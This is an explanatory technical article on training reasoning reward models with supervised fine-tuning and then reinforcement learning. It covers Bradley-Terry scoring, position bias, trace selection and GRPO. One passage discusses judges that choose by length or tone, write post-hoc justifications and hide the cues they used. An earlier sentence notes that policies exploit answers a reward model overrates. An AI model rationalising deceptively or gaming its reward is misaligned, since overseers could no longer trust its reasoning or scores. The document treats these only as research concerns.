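# Training reward models that reason before they judge: supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning

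## Reward models that output a score and reward models that write a judgment

A reward model scores or compares another model's answers. Developers of large language models use reward models mostly in training. A language model first learns to predict text, which alone does not make its answers helpful or correct, so developers train it further with a signal about which answers are better. People cannot judge every answer that a long training run generates, so a reward model learns from a limited set of judgments and then provides the signal in people's place.

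Most reward models have output only a number. A newer kind, the reasoning reward model, writes out its reasoning and then gives its judgment as text. Developers usually build one in two steps: they fine-tune a language model on examples of reasoned judging, then apply reinforcement learning that rewards correct judgments. It is not obvious that writing out the reasoning helps, since a model that outputs only a number also does a great deal of internal computation, though far less in total. Whether a result is evidence that the written reasoning helps depends on what the researchers compared it with.

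### Preference data and its use

Reward models learn from preference data, in which each entry has a prompt, two answers and a label marking the better one. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Answer A is "Dolphin and shark." Answer B names sharks, whales and dolphins. B is fuller, but the user asked for only two species, so A is better.

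Labels can come from human annotators, another AI model, or an automatic check such as a known solution to a maths problem. Human labels are noisy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that when the researchers picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Some of a reward model's prediction errors therefore come from disagreement among people.

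The best-known use of preference data is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It begins with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the language model on prompts paired with good answers, raising the probability of each successive token (a word or part of a word) in those answers. Developers then collect comparisons and train the reward model on them. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model generates its own answers, the reward model scores them, and updates make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early case, used about 10,000 example answers, 33,000 prompts with compared answers, and 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning.

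The model under training in that last stage is the policy, written $\pi$. Its objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the policy's answer and $r(x,y)$ the reward model's score. The second term is a penalty on the distance between the policy and a frozen copy of it from before this stage, and $\beta$ sets how heavy the penalty is. Developers include it because the reward model is only a proxy. A policy under strong pressure to raise its score will also find answers that the reward model overrates.

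### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard way to get scores out of comparisons goes back to a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the probability of a judge preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ depends on the two scores:

$$P(y_a\succ y_b\mid x)=\frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a}+e^{r_b}}=\sigma(r_a-r_b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

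Suppose a reward model gives "Dolphin and shark" a score of 2 and the three-animal answer a score of 1. The predicted probability that a judge prefers "Dolphin and shark" is then $e^2/(e^2+e^1)\approx 7.39/(7.39+2.72)$, or about 0.73.

Training adjusts the scores so that the observed labels become as probable as possible. For each labelled pair the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}\big)$$

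In the example, the loss is about 0.31 if the answer with the score of 2 is labelled as better, and about 1.31 if the other answer is. The gradient shrinks as the better answer's lead grows, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect on training.

Only the difference between scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73 and the same loss. A score of 2 therefore means nothing on its own. Because the two answers in a training pair share a prompt, the loss also does not determine how scores on one prompt relate to scores on another. Mahan and colleagues note that this can cause problems in reinforcement learning, and that earlier work dealt with it by subtracting the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. They also invert the formula to recover the score difference, $\log\big(P/(1-P)\big)$, which for $P=0.73$ gives the original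 gap of 1. Any model that outputs a preference probability can therefore provide a score relative to a reference answer, even if it does not compute a score internally.

To build this kind of reward model, developers replace a language model's output layer, which assigns a probability to every possible next token, with a small linear layer called a scalar head. The scalar head turns the model's internal state at the final token into one number. Reward models that output a number directly are called discriminative. Not all of them use the Bradley-Terry loss. When each solution is either right or wrong, as in mathematics, developers often train the model on one solution at a time to predict the probability that it is correct.

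### Scalar head, answer-only and reasoning reward models

A generative reward model keeps the language model's ordinary output layer and writes its judgment, the verdict, as text. Some generative reward models write other text before the verdict and others write only the verdict, so there are three designs, counting reward models that output a score.

| Design | What it outputs | Text before the verdict | What supervised training teaches |
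|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head (discriminative) | A number, $r_\theta(x,y)$ | None | A higher number for the labelled answer |
| Answer-only reward model | A verdict token $v$, with probability $p_\theta(v\mid x,y_a,y_b)$ | None | The labelled verdict |
| Reasoning reward model | A trace $t$, then a verdict $v$ | The trace | A demonstrated trace, then the labelled verdict |

The reasoning reward model works by sampling twice. It draws a trace, which is the text of its reasoning, and then draws a verdict given that trace:

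$$t\sim p_\theta(t\mid x,y_a,y_b),\qquad v\sim p_\theta(v\mid x,y_a,y_b,t)$$

Different traces for the same pair can end in different verdicts. The model's overall probability for a verdict is an average over all the traces it could write. Nobody can compute this average exactly, so developers approximate it by sampling several traces and either taking a majority vote or averaging the verdict probabilities. An answer-only reward model gives its probability in one step, so repeated sampling would add no information.

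An answer-only reward model and a scalar head both judge without writing anything first, but their output formats differ. A reasoning reward model uses the same output format as an answer-only one but writes its reasoning before the judgment. If a reasoning reward model beats a scalar head, that does not show that reasoning caused the gain, which might come from keeping the output layer the language model was pretrained with. A cleaner test compares the reasoning reward model with an answer-only reward model that has the same starting model and the same labels. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes such a baseline, but many comparisons do not. Even this test does not isolate the effect of reasoning when a stronger model wrote the demonstrated traces, because the traces then carry information that the labels lack.

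### Pairwise verdicts, pointwise verdicts and position bias

A pairwise reward model reads two answers together and picks one. A pointwise reward model scores one answer at a time, and answers are compared by their scores. Scalar heads are nearly always pointwise, while generative reward models come in both forms. A pairwise model can compare the answers directly, which is presumably easier than placing each on an absolute scale, but it can also make an error that pointwise models do not make.

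Position bias is the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Researchers detect it by swapping the two answers and checking whether the judge still picks the same one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) popularised prompting ordinary language models to act as judges. It found strong position bias in all the judges it tested, most of which favoured the first answer.

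Recent judges still change their verdicts when the order of the two answers is swapped. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, tested four small open models on 534 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark of hard comparisons, and asked for brief reasoning before each verdict. Swapping the order changed the chosen answer in 31.5% to 50.4% of pairs, depending on the model. Repeating the same order on a subset of 100 pairs changed no verdicts, so random variation does not explain the flips. The judges' original verdicts were right 47% to 51% of the time on the pairs that flipped, which is about chance, and 60% to 69% of the time on the pairs that did not. This suggests that order decides the verdict when the model has little other basis for choosing. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a similarly wide range of inconsistent verdicts on 1,120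 pairs: 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 76.2% for the older Llama 3 8B.

The direction of the bias also varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 samples from a summarisation benchmark. It chose whichever answer came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave only 142 order-dependent verdicts and had a much weaker preference for one position. A correction that assumes a preference for the first answer would make some current judges worse.

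The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning reduces position bias. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) measured how far judgments moved when the order of the answers changed and found fewer extreme shifts when judges did not reason first. In the same paper, however, judges that ranked a whole list of answers showed the least position bias when they compared the answers pair by pair along the way, which is a kind of intermediate reasoning.

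To reduce position bias during training, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, a project at Meta, put both orders of each pair of answers into the same batch and rewarded the judge only when it was right in both. They also trained a pointwise version, which answer order can't affect because it sees only one answer at a time, though its scores can still vary from one sampled trace to the next.

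Accuracy figures also depend on how a benchmark handles position bias. A judge that always picks the first answer scores about 50% if each pair is shown once in random order, but zero if a pair counts only when the judge is right in both orders. Whitehouse and colleagues require both orders to be correct for JudgeBench but use a single random order for several other benchmarks, so their percentages are not comparable across benchmarks.

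### Origins, 2022 to 2025

Prompted judges could already write reasoning before a verdict in 2023. Training a model to do it well needed traces to learn from, and preference data has none. The way around this came from work on question answering. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR* (short for "Self-Taught Reasoner"), had a model produce its own training traces in a loop:

1. Prompt the model with a few worked examples and have it write a trace and an answer for every question in a dataset.
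2. Keep the traces that end in the correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, show it the correct answer as a hint and have it write a new trace. Keep that trace if it reaches the answer, and delete the hint from the stored example.
4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept, and repeat with the improved model until accuracy stops rising.

A 6-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.5% on a five-way multiple-choice test of common sense, 12.5 points above the same model fine-tuned to answer directly.

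Zelikman and colleagues point out that the loop is a rough form of reinforcement learning. Written for a judge with label $l$, the corresponding update is

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(v=l)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(t,v\mid x,y_a,y_b)\big]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}(v=l)$ equals 1 when the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise, so it removes traces with wrong verdicts, as step 2 does.

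This filter is poorly suited to judging because a random guess between two options is right half the time, compared with one time in five for five options, so many bad traces get through. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) had this problem in *Generative Verifiers* when they trained models to check solutions to maths problems. To address it, they showed a correct reference solution to the model that wrote the training traces, but not to the model they were training.

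Their reward model was pointwise. It read one solution and answered "Yes" or "No" to whether the solution was correct, and the probability of "Yes" served as the score. One of their examples shows how a reasoning trace can help. A man cancels a 60-dollar cable package and buys one streaming service for 10 dollars and a bundle of two more, which normally cost 10 dollars each, at 20% off. The proposed solution overlooks the word "each", prices the bundle at 8 dollars and concludes that he saves 42 dollars instead of 34. The discriminative model gave this solution a score of 0.999, while the reasoning reward model calculated the bundle's price, found the mismatch and gave it 0.0015.

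The aggregate results are less dramatic. Zhang and colleagues tested the models by best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N solutions and the reward model picks one. When the generative reward model answered without writing a reasoning trace, it did about as well as the discriminative model or slightly better. Most of the improvement came when it wrote a trace first. On college-level abstract algebra, accuracy was 37.9% without selection, 50% with the discriminative model and 53.5% with the reasoning reward model. On elementary mathematics, the two reward models differed by half a percentage point. The advantage was larger on competition problems harder than any in the training data, where the reasoning reward model matched the discriminative model's 32-solution result with 6.4 times fewer solutions. The reasoning reward model's scores were averaged over 32 traces per solution,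 although on college mathematics a single trace could also beat the discriminative model. The discriminative baseline was trained to classify solutions as right or wrong and was not a Bradley-Terry model.

The same year, Mahan and colleagues trained models to give pairwise verdicts on general preferences and compared them with a Bradley-Terry baseline. All the models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Applying the STaR filter, which meant fine-tuning only on traces with right verdicts, did not improve accuracy on held-out data. The fine-tuned model scored 67.4%, against 67.75% for the original model when prompted to reason. Accuracy reached 73.9% when they also used the wrong traces, pairing a trace that reached the right verdict with one that reached the wrong verdict and applying direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that raises the probability of the better output in a pair relative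 to the worse. This was level with the Bradley-Terry and answer-only models, which scored 73% to 74%.

The paper's evidence for reasoning comes from data unlike the training set. On RewardBench, a general benchmark, the DPO-trained reasoning model scored 81.9% and the answer-only model 78.9%. This support is weaker than it looks, because the reasoning model's score is a majority vote over 32 traces, and the paper reports that voting added 3.8 points on that benchmark, which is more than the gap between the two models. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. After training on maths, code and logic data, the reasoning model scored 87.2% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, the answer-only model scored 70.8%, and the Bradley-Terry model did worse than chance. On held-out data of the same kind as the training set, the models that did not reason did better, scoring about 94% against 90.2%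 for the reasoning model.

Zhang and colleagues trained on a fixed collection of traces. Mahan and colleagues trained in rounds, and in each round the model wrote a new batch of traces and then trained on it. In 2025 it became common for the reward model to write new traces throughout training and to be rewarded directly for correct verdicts. Both Whitehouse and colleagues and Chen and colleagues did this with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several outputs for the same input. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), lists GRPO for several other generative reward models from 2025 and 2026.

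### The case for reasoning first, and the case against

The argument for reasoning before judging is that some judgments depend on work that is hard to do in a single step. It helps to solve an equation before deciding which of two solutions is right, or to state an instruction before checking whether an answer obeys it. In the ocean-animals example, the untrained judge listed qualities such as depth and level of detail and chose the longer answer. The trained judge noted that the user had asked for two species, counted three in answer B and chose A. Chen and colleagues instruct their model to classify the prompt first. For a maths, coding or other reasoning problem, it then writes its own solution before it looks at the two answers, and for ordinary conversation it writes a list of weighted criteria. If the argument is right, reasoning should help most when the judge can work out a definite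 answer, and much less when the label reflects taste.

The most obvious objection to reasoning reward models is the compute they need. A scalar head processes the prompt and the answer once. A reasoning reward model has to generate its trace token by token, often hundreds or thousands of tokens, and a vote over 32 traces multiplies that by 32. In reinforcement learning, this happens for every answer the policy produces. Liu and colleagues list higher latency as a main practical drawback of generative reward models and suggest lighter or staged checks where volume is high. It is also not settled whether the extra compute improves accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes generative reward models as tending to trail existing ones on benchmarks, while Chen and colleagues report the opposite for theirs.

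The other objection is that the trace need not drive the verdict. In the formula for the reasoning reward model, the verdict depends on the prompt, the two answers and the trace, but the model can still ignore the trace. It could choose an answer by its length or tone and then write a plausible argument for that choice. Related behaviour is well documented in language models generally. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), a study of rationalisation in language-model judges, reviews earlier experiments in which models used hidden cues to reach an answer and left those cues out of their written reasoning. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the generated text alone is not enough to distinguish genuine reasoning from justification after the fact. Training on verdicts does not solve this problem, because a correct verdict receives the same reward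 whatever the trace contains.

These objections are separate from accuracy. A trace might improve the verdict without accurately describing how the model reached it, for instance because the extra tokens give the model more room to compute. Someone who only wants a better training signal might accept that, but it is more of a concern for someone who wants to read the trace to find out why the reward model prefers one answer.

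## Collecting reasoning demonstrations and fine-tuning on them

Preference data contains no reasoning traces, so developers usually get them from a teacher, a stronger model that writes out its reasoning as it judges the same comparisons. They fine-tune the reward model on the teacher's output before reinforcement learning begins. This stage, called the warm-up, is small by the standards of language-model training, often using between 1,000 and 10,000 examples. Some teams skip it and go straight to reinforcement learning.

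This stage involves choosing comparisons, obtaining reasoning traces for them, discarding unsuitable traces and fine-tuning on the rest. Published methods differ mostly in how they obtain traces and which ones they discard.

### Choosing comparisons

For RM-R1, Chen and colleagues assembled about 72,000 labelled comparisons, about 54,000 from a public collection called Skywork Reward Preference 80K and the rest from coding and maths datasets. They had first removed about 30% of the Skywork data because every rejected answer in that part contained a stray formatting marker that the preferred answers lacked. A reward model could get all those pairs right by looking for the marker, and a teacher explaining the labels would have to find some other reason for them. The team then set aside 8,700 comparisons, about 12% of the total, for the warm-up.

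Comparisons can also be selected by difficulty. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CE-RM*, started from the same Skywork collection and used the model they were about to train, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, to judge each comparison several times. They kept the roughly 29,000 comparisons that it judged correctly in at most 60% of attempts, since a model has little to learn from those it already gets right. From these they drew about 12,000, balanced across task types.

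### What the judging prompt asks for

The prompt determines what a trace looks like. In RM-R1, the teacher and the trained model use the same prompt, under which the judge first classifies the task as "reasoning" or "chat". Reasoning covers maths, coding and questions that need domain knowledge or several steps of inference, and for these the judge writes its own solution. Chat covers open-ended or factual conversation, rewriting and safety questions, and for these the judge writes weighted criteria and explains the weights. On both kinds of task, it quotes or summarises the answers as it evaluates them.

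In one printed example, two answers list the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The trained model weighted accuracy at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30%, clarity at 20% and helpfulness at 10%, and it preferred the answer it judged more accurate. It marked the other answer down partly for listing vision loss, which it called untypical, although eye damage is a recognised complication of the disease. A model can therefore choose sensible criteria and still make factual errors when applying them.

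Chen and colleagues measured the prompt's effect by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with reinforcement learning alone under three prompts. RewardBench accuracy was 89.5% with a plain prompt, 90.1% with instructions to give criteria or a solution, and 90.8% with an added instruction to give the classification. RewardBench has about 3,000 comparisons, so each gain is roughly the size of the sampling error.

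RM-R1 reads both answers before it writes its criteria, so it could choose criteria that suit the answer it already favours. Hu and colleagues prevent this by having the judge write criteria from the user's prompt alone. They tested this on Qwen3-Max, a large model from Alibaba, without further training. On RM-Bench, a benchmark built around subtle errors and misleading style, accuracy was 79.8% with no explicit criteria, 81.5% with criteria written after reading the answer, and 83.0% with criteria written beforehand. On RewardBench, the three results differed by at most 0.6 points. The benefit may not carry over to pairwise judges. Qwen3-Max scored one answer at a time, so without shared criteria it could hold each answer to a different standard, whereas a pairwise judge applies one set of criteria to both.

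### Hiding the label from the teacher or showing it

A teacher model can judge a comparison without knowing the label, or it can explain a label that the developer supplies. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) took the first approach in *Think-RM*. They collected ten judgments from the open reasoning model QwQ-32B for each of the roughly 10,000 human-labelled comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference. For each comparison, they kept the longest trace whose verdict matched the human label. They dropped comparisons for which all ten verdicts were wrong, which left about 6,000. They also trained a version that predicts how strongly the annotator preferred an answer, on a six-step scale. This version had only 4,000 comparisons to train on, because a trace had to match the exact step.

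With the label hidden, the teacher at least has to reach the verdict by itself. But the filter then removes the comparisons on which the teacher consistently disagrees with the label, either because they are too hard for it or because the label is wrong. Removing mislabeled comparisons is useful, but the filter cannot distinguish them from the hard ones, which are worth keeping.

Surprisingly many comparisons were lost. A judge that flipped a coin would get all ten attempts wrong on about one comparison in a thousand. If QwQ-32B was wrong every time on 40% of the comparisons, its accuracy on this dataset was below 60%. Yet Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured the same model at 90.4% on RewardBench in *ReasonGRM*, a separate project from RM-R1. HelpSteer2-Preference may be much harder, but some of the missing comparisons may also be ties, which neither version of the labels can represent.

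A stricter filter discards even more. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) built a reward model for fiction from just over 4,000 pairs of stories labelled by professional screenwriters. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each pair in both orders without seeing the label, and they kept a pair only if both verdicts matched the screenwriter's. About 1,400 pairs (35%) remained. Random verdicts would both match the label 25% of the time, so Gemini must often have disagreed with the screenwriters or with itself. Li and colleagues reused the discarded pairs in reinforcement learning, which needs labels but no traces, so the hard cases were missing only from the warm-up. Hong and colleagues, by contrast, describe their binary model as trained on the 6,000 alone.

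Showing the teacher the label avoids these losses. The main text of *RM-R1* describes the teacher as justifying the labelled answer, but the appendix indicates that this happened for only about a quarter of the traces. Claude 3.7 Sonnet first judged the comparisons and got about 25% wrong, mostly on harder chat questions, which implies that it had not been given the labels. For those cases, Chen and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 to write a corrected trace from the original prompt, the wrong trace and the correct verdict. They chose this order after looking at samples, in which Claude did well on easier tasks and paid attention to safety, while o3 was better on hard tasks but tended to put helpfulness ahead of safety.

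A teacher that knows the verdict may justify it after the fact, because it can nearly always write an argument for the verdict, whether or not that argument would have led to it. In mathematics the right answer limits what the argument can be, but in chat, where most of Claude's errors were, o3 could probably have argued for either side. If a label was wrong, o3 wrote a fluent defence of the worse answer. The reward model then has to imitate these traces without seeing the label, and it might learn to pick a side early and argue for it. Hiding the label from the teacher reduces this risk but does not remove it, because a lucky guess also passes the filter, and ten attempts give plenty of chances for one.

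### Choosing among traces with the right verdict

Several traces for the same comparison often reach the right verdict, and developers disagree about which is best to learn from. Hong and colleagues prefer long ones because they contain more checking, backtracking and consideration of alternatives. To test this, they trained one reward model on the longest correct trace for each comparison and another on the shortest. The model trained on the longest traces was more accurate on every benchmark, but it also wrote longer traces when judging, which takes more compute. The test shows that the shortest traces are a poor choice, but not that the longest are the best, since they didn't compare either with traces picked at random.

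They also compared kinds of trace. HelpSteer2-Preference includes short justifications by human annotators, and QwQ-32B produces both long reasoning and a tidy explanation at the end. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each of these, using the same 6,000 comparisons and no reinforcement learning, and got the following accuracies.

| Fine-tuned on | Average output on RewardBench | HelpSteer2 (held out) | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
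|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human justifications | 113 tokens | 81.0% | 72.0% | 80.8% | 67.8% |
| QwQ-32B's final explanations | 453 tokens | 76.1% | 72.0% | 78.3% | 67.5% |
| QwQ-32B's working (longest) | 2,267 tokens | 74.9% | 71.5% | 85.4% | 75.2% |

Training on human justifications worked best on data similar to the training set, by about five points or more. Training on long reasoning did better by a similar margin on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which differ more from the training set. The two performed about the same on HelpSteer3, which differs only moderately. The best demonstrations therefore depend on where the reward model will be used, though training on long reasoning leads to twenty times as much text as training on human justifications.

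*ReasonGRM* argues for confident, direct traces instead. Its authors also wanted to avoid relying on a proprietary teacher, so they made their own. They began with reinforcement learning on QwQ-32B, rewarding correct verdicts and using no demonstrations. The resulting model then wrote several traces for each comparison, and they discarded those with wrong verdicts and scored the rest:

$$R^*=\left(\frac{1}{|t|}\sum_{k=1}^{|t|}p(t_k)\right)\times\left(\frac{1}{|v|}\sum_{k=1}^{|v|}p(v_k)\right)$$

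Here $p(t_k)$ is the probability the model assigned to the $k$-th token of the trace when generating it, and $p(v_k)$ is the same for the verdict. A trace with an average token probability of 0.8 and a verdict probability of 0.99 scores 0.79, while one with 0.7 and 0.9 scores 0.63. The team fine-tuned the original QwQ-32B on the highest-scoring trace for each comparison, then ran a final round of reinforcement learning.

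Because the formula uses averages, it does not directly penalise length. It does favour predictable text, such as a restatement of the question, which is not necessarily sound reasoning. Selecting traces by $R^*$ had a small measured benefit. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three other models on traces chosen by $R^*$ and on correct traces chosen at random. For Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench accuracy was 82.1% with $R^*$ selection and 81.9% with random selection. The corresponding figures were 84.9% and 84.1% for Qwen2.5 7B, and 89.6% and 88.8% for Qwen2.5 14B. Before fine-tuning, the three models scored 71.3%, 79.8% and 82.3%, so most of the improvement came from training on correct traces, however they were chosen.

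### One comparison from label to training example

*ReasonGRM* includes an example comparison in which a user asks how long it takes to become a certified public accountant. Answer A is a single sentence that lists four to five years of education, six to twelve months for the exam, and one to two years of experience. Answer B is a long formatted breakdown that lists two to three years of education, then adds that most states require 150 semester hours, or about five years of full-time study. The raw data contains only the question, the two answers, and a label favouring A.

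The paper shows two traces for this comparison, one from the finished ReasonGRM model and one from the untrained QwQ-32B. They can stand in for two attempts by the same teacher.

The first trace identifies a conflict between B's two figures for education. It calculates that 150 hours means about five years in total, since a bachelor's degree takes 120 hours, and this fits A's figure. It counts detail in B's favor but gives more weight to the misleading number because the user asked about time. The final verdict is A, which matches the label, so the trace is kept.

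The second trace also includes both figures, but it describes the five years as a clarification of the two to three. It changes direction several times and ends with a verdict for B as the more thorough and informative answer. The developer rejects the trace because the verdict is wrong, even though the trace contains the observation that should have determined it.

The finished training example has four parts:

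| Part | Content | Does the model learn to produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Compare two answers, reason first, end with A or B | No |
| Material to judge | The user's question, answer A and answer B | No |
| Trace | The first trace, ending with the conclusion that A is better | Yes |
| Verdict | A | Yes |

The input does not include the label. If the developer showed the label to the teacher, they have to remove it before fine-tuning, along with any phrase in the trace that refers to it. The better answer should come first in about half of the examples, or the model could learn to always choose the first answer.

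If the second trace had still wavered but ended with A, both traces would have passed the verdict check. The rule in *Think-RM* would then have picked the longer, wavering trace, while $R^*$ would probably have picked the direct one.

### Training a model to write justifications

Calling a large teacher for every comparison becomes expensive when there are a million of them. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R²*, trained a separate model for the job. They used HelpSteer3, which has 40,500 comparisons with written feedback from human annotators, to teach a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to take a comparison with its label and write a justification. This model then wrote four candidate justifications for each of a million labelled comparisons that had none, and a formula chose among them:

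$$\text{score}(j)=-\frac{\log p(j\mid x,y_a,y_b,l)}{\log p(j)}$$

The numerator uses the probability of the justification $j$ given the comparison and its label, and the denominator uses its probability with no context. Suppose two candidates both have a log-probability of −150 in context. The first has a log-probability of −300 without context, so it scores −0.5. The second is more generic, with a log-probability of −200 without context, so it scores −0.75 and is rejected. The rule therefore selects justifications that are specific to the comparison.

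A reward model fine-tuned on these million examples then went through three rounds of self-training on unlabelled pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. In each round, it predicted which answer was better, and the justifying model wrote a reason for the prediction. Wrong predictions would therefore go back into the training data with plausible justifications. To limit this, Wang and colleagues took a majority vote over several predictions and kept the 500,000 most confident of 750,000 examples per round. Keeping 300,000 or 700,000 gave lower accuracy. The main recipe uses only supervised fine-tuning, which is much larger than an ordinary warm-up and is not followed by the usual reinforcement learning stage.

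The traces here are all justifications written after the fact, but training on them still raised static accuracy. The full 8-billion-parameter model scored 85.7% on RM-Bench, against 80.4% for a version trained without any reasoning, only on labels and predictions. When the reward model's own traces replaced the separate model's justifications on the unlabelled data, accuracy was 84.1%. In a smaller test with 100,000 comparisons, training on justifications from the trained 14-billion-parameter model gave 74.3% accuracy, compared with 66.2% for justifications from a prompted DeepSeek-R1 and 64.7% for those from a prompted GPT-4o. The 14-billion-parameter model had learned from 40,500 human explanations that the prompted models had not seen, so this result is better evidence for the value of human-written reasons than for the value of small teachers.

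### Demonstrations for pointwise scoring

A pointwise reward model needs demonstrations that end in a score, but preference data says only which of two answers is better. Hu and colleagues get scores from the teacher and use the labels to check them:

1. Qwen3-Max writes three sets of criteria from the user's prompt alone.
2. Under each set, it evaluates each answer three times, with scores from 0 to 10 in half-point steps.
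3. The comparison survives only if, within each set, every score for the preferred answer is higher than every score for the rejected one. This makes 27 score comparisons in all.
4. The set of criteria with the least variable scores is selected, and the comparison is dropped if even those scores vary too much.
5. The evaluation with the median score becomes the demonstration, for only one of the two answers.

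Keeping one answer lets the team reuse the same comparisons in reinforcement learning without having revealed the label. The team also chooses which answer to keep so that scores spread evenly across the scale.

About 2,200 of the 12,000 comparisons passed the filter. It requires consistency as well as correctness, so it removes close calls even when the teacher usually gets them right. Fine-tuning alone on the remaining comparisons still raised average accuracy over RewardBench, its harder successor RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench from 72.8% to 76.5%. It also reduced the variance of an answer's score across freshly written criteria from 1.42 to 0.89.

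### The fine-tuning loss

For pairwise models, the loss on one example with trace $t$ and label $l$ is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{k=1}^{|t|}\log p_\theta(t_k\mid x,y_a,y_b,t_{<k})\;-\;\log p_\theta(v=l\mid x,y_a,y_b,t)$$

where $t_{<k}$ means the tokens of the trace before the $k$-th. *RM-R1* and *Think-RM* both use this loss, though they write it differently. *CE-RM* has a matching pair of terms, one for the criteria given only the user's prompt and one for the evaluation given the prompt, the answer and the criteria.

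The loss trains the model to imitate every token of the demonstration, and the verdict is only a small part of it. If a trace has 400 tokens and the model predicts each with probability 0.7, the trace contributes about 143 to the loss. If the model gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.5, the verdict contributes 0.69. Raising that probability to 1 would lower the total by less than half a percent, which is less than the model would gain by copying the teacher's phrasing slightly better.

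Even that small term teaches the model little about judging, because a trace normally states its conclusion just before the verdict, as in the accountancy example, and the model can predict the verdict by copying it. Anything the model learns about judging must come from the tokens that assess the answers, such as those pointing out that B's two figures are inconsistent. The loss gives those tokens no more weight than the filler around them. Chen and colleagues warn that models trained this way often overfit to patterns in the demonstrations, and give this as their reason for adding reinforcement learning.

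Fine-tuning takes little compute. RM-R1 trains on its 8,700 examples once in batches of 128, for about 68 updates. Think-RM trains on its 6,000 examples five times in batches of 256, for roughly 120 updates, which takes about an hour on eight A100 GPUs.

During fine-tuning, the model always predicts the verdict from the teacher's trace. When it judges a new comparison, it must use its own trace, where an early mistake can carry through to the verdict. Fine-tuning doesn't train it to recover from such mistakes. Rejected traces are also left out of the loss, so nothing in the loss specifically lowers the probability of reasoning that leads to a wrong verdict.

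## Reinforcement learning on the correctness of the verdict

Unlike fine-tuning, reinforcement learning trains the reward model on traces it generated itself, including those that end in a wrong verdict. A program compares each verdict with the preference label, and training then makes traces with correct verdicts more likely and the others less likely.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a further reason for this stage when they built the reward model DeepSeek-GRM, described in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. While collecting demonstrations, they gave the model the label as a hint on some comparisons, and some of the resulting traces cut the critique short, especially on reasoning tasks.

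### From a label to a reward

A preference label records only which answer is better, but that is enough to check a verdict. Training on one comparison works as follows:

1. The current model judges the comparison several times, usually five to eight, with random sampling so that the traces differ.
2. A program extracts the verdict from each output. RM-R1's prompt asks for A or B between a pair of answer tags, so a text search can find it.
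3. The program compares each verdict with the label and assigns a reward, such as 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
4. It subtracts the group's average reward from each sample's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the sample's advantage.
5. The update raises the probability of every token in samples with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in samples with a negative one.

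The reward takes little compute because no second model has to grade the reasoning traces. Some recipes also reward the quality of the trace, but the correctness of the verdict remains the main signal.

All the tokens in a sample share one advantage, so the method can't credit good steps separately from bad ones. In the accountancy example, the rejected trace included the five-year figure that should have settled the question, then ended with the wrong verdict. Reinforcement learning would lower the probability of that observation along with everything else in the trace. Training on many samples partly corrects this, since useful observations should appear more often in traces that end with the correct verdict.

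### The GRPO objective

For a comparison $q=(x,y_a,y_b)$, let $o_i$ be the $i$-th of $G$ sampled outputs (trace and verdict together) and $R_i$ its reward. GRPO maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Bigg[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{k=1}^{|o_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,k}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,k},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\Big)\Bigg]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

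$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{s},\qquad \rho_{i,k}=\frac{p_\theta(o_{i,k}\mid q,o_{i,<k})}{p_{\mathrm{old}}(o_{i,k}\mid q,o_{i,<k})}$$

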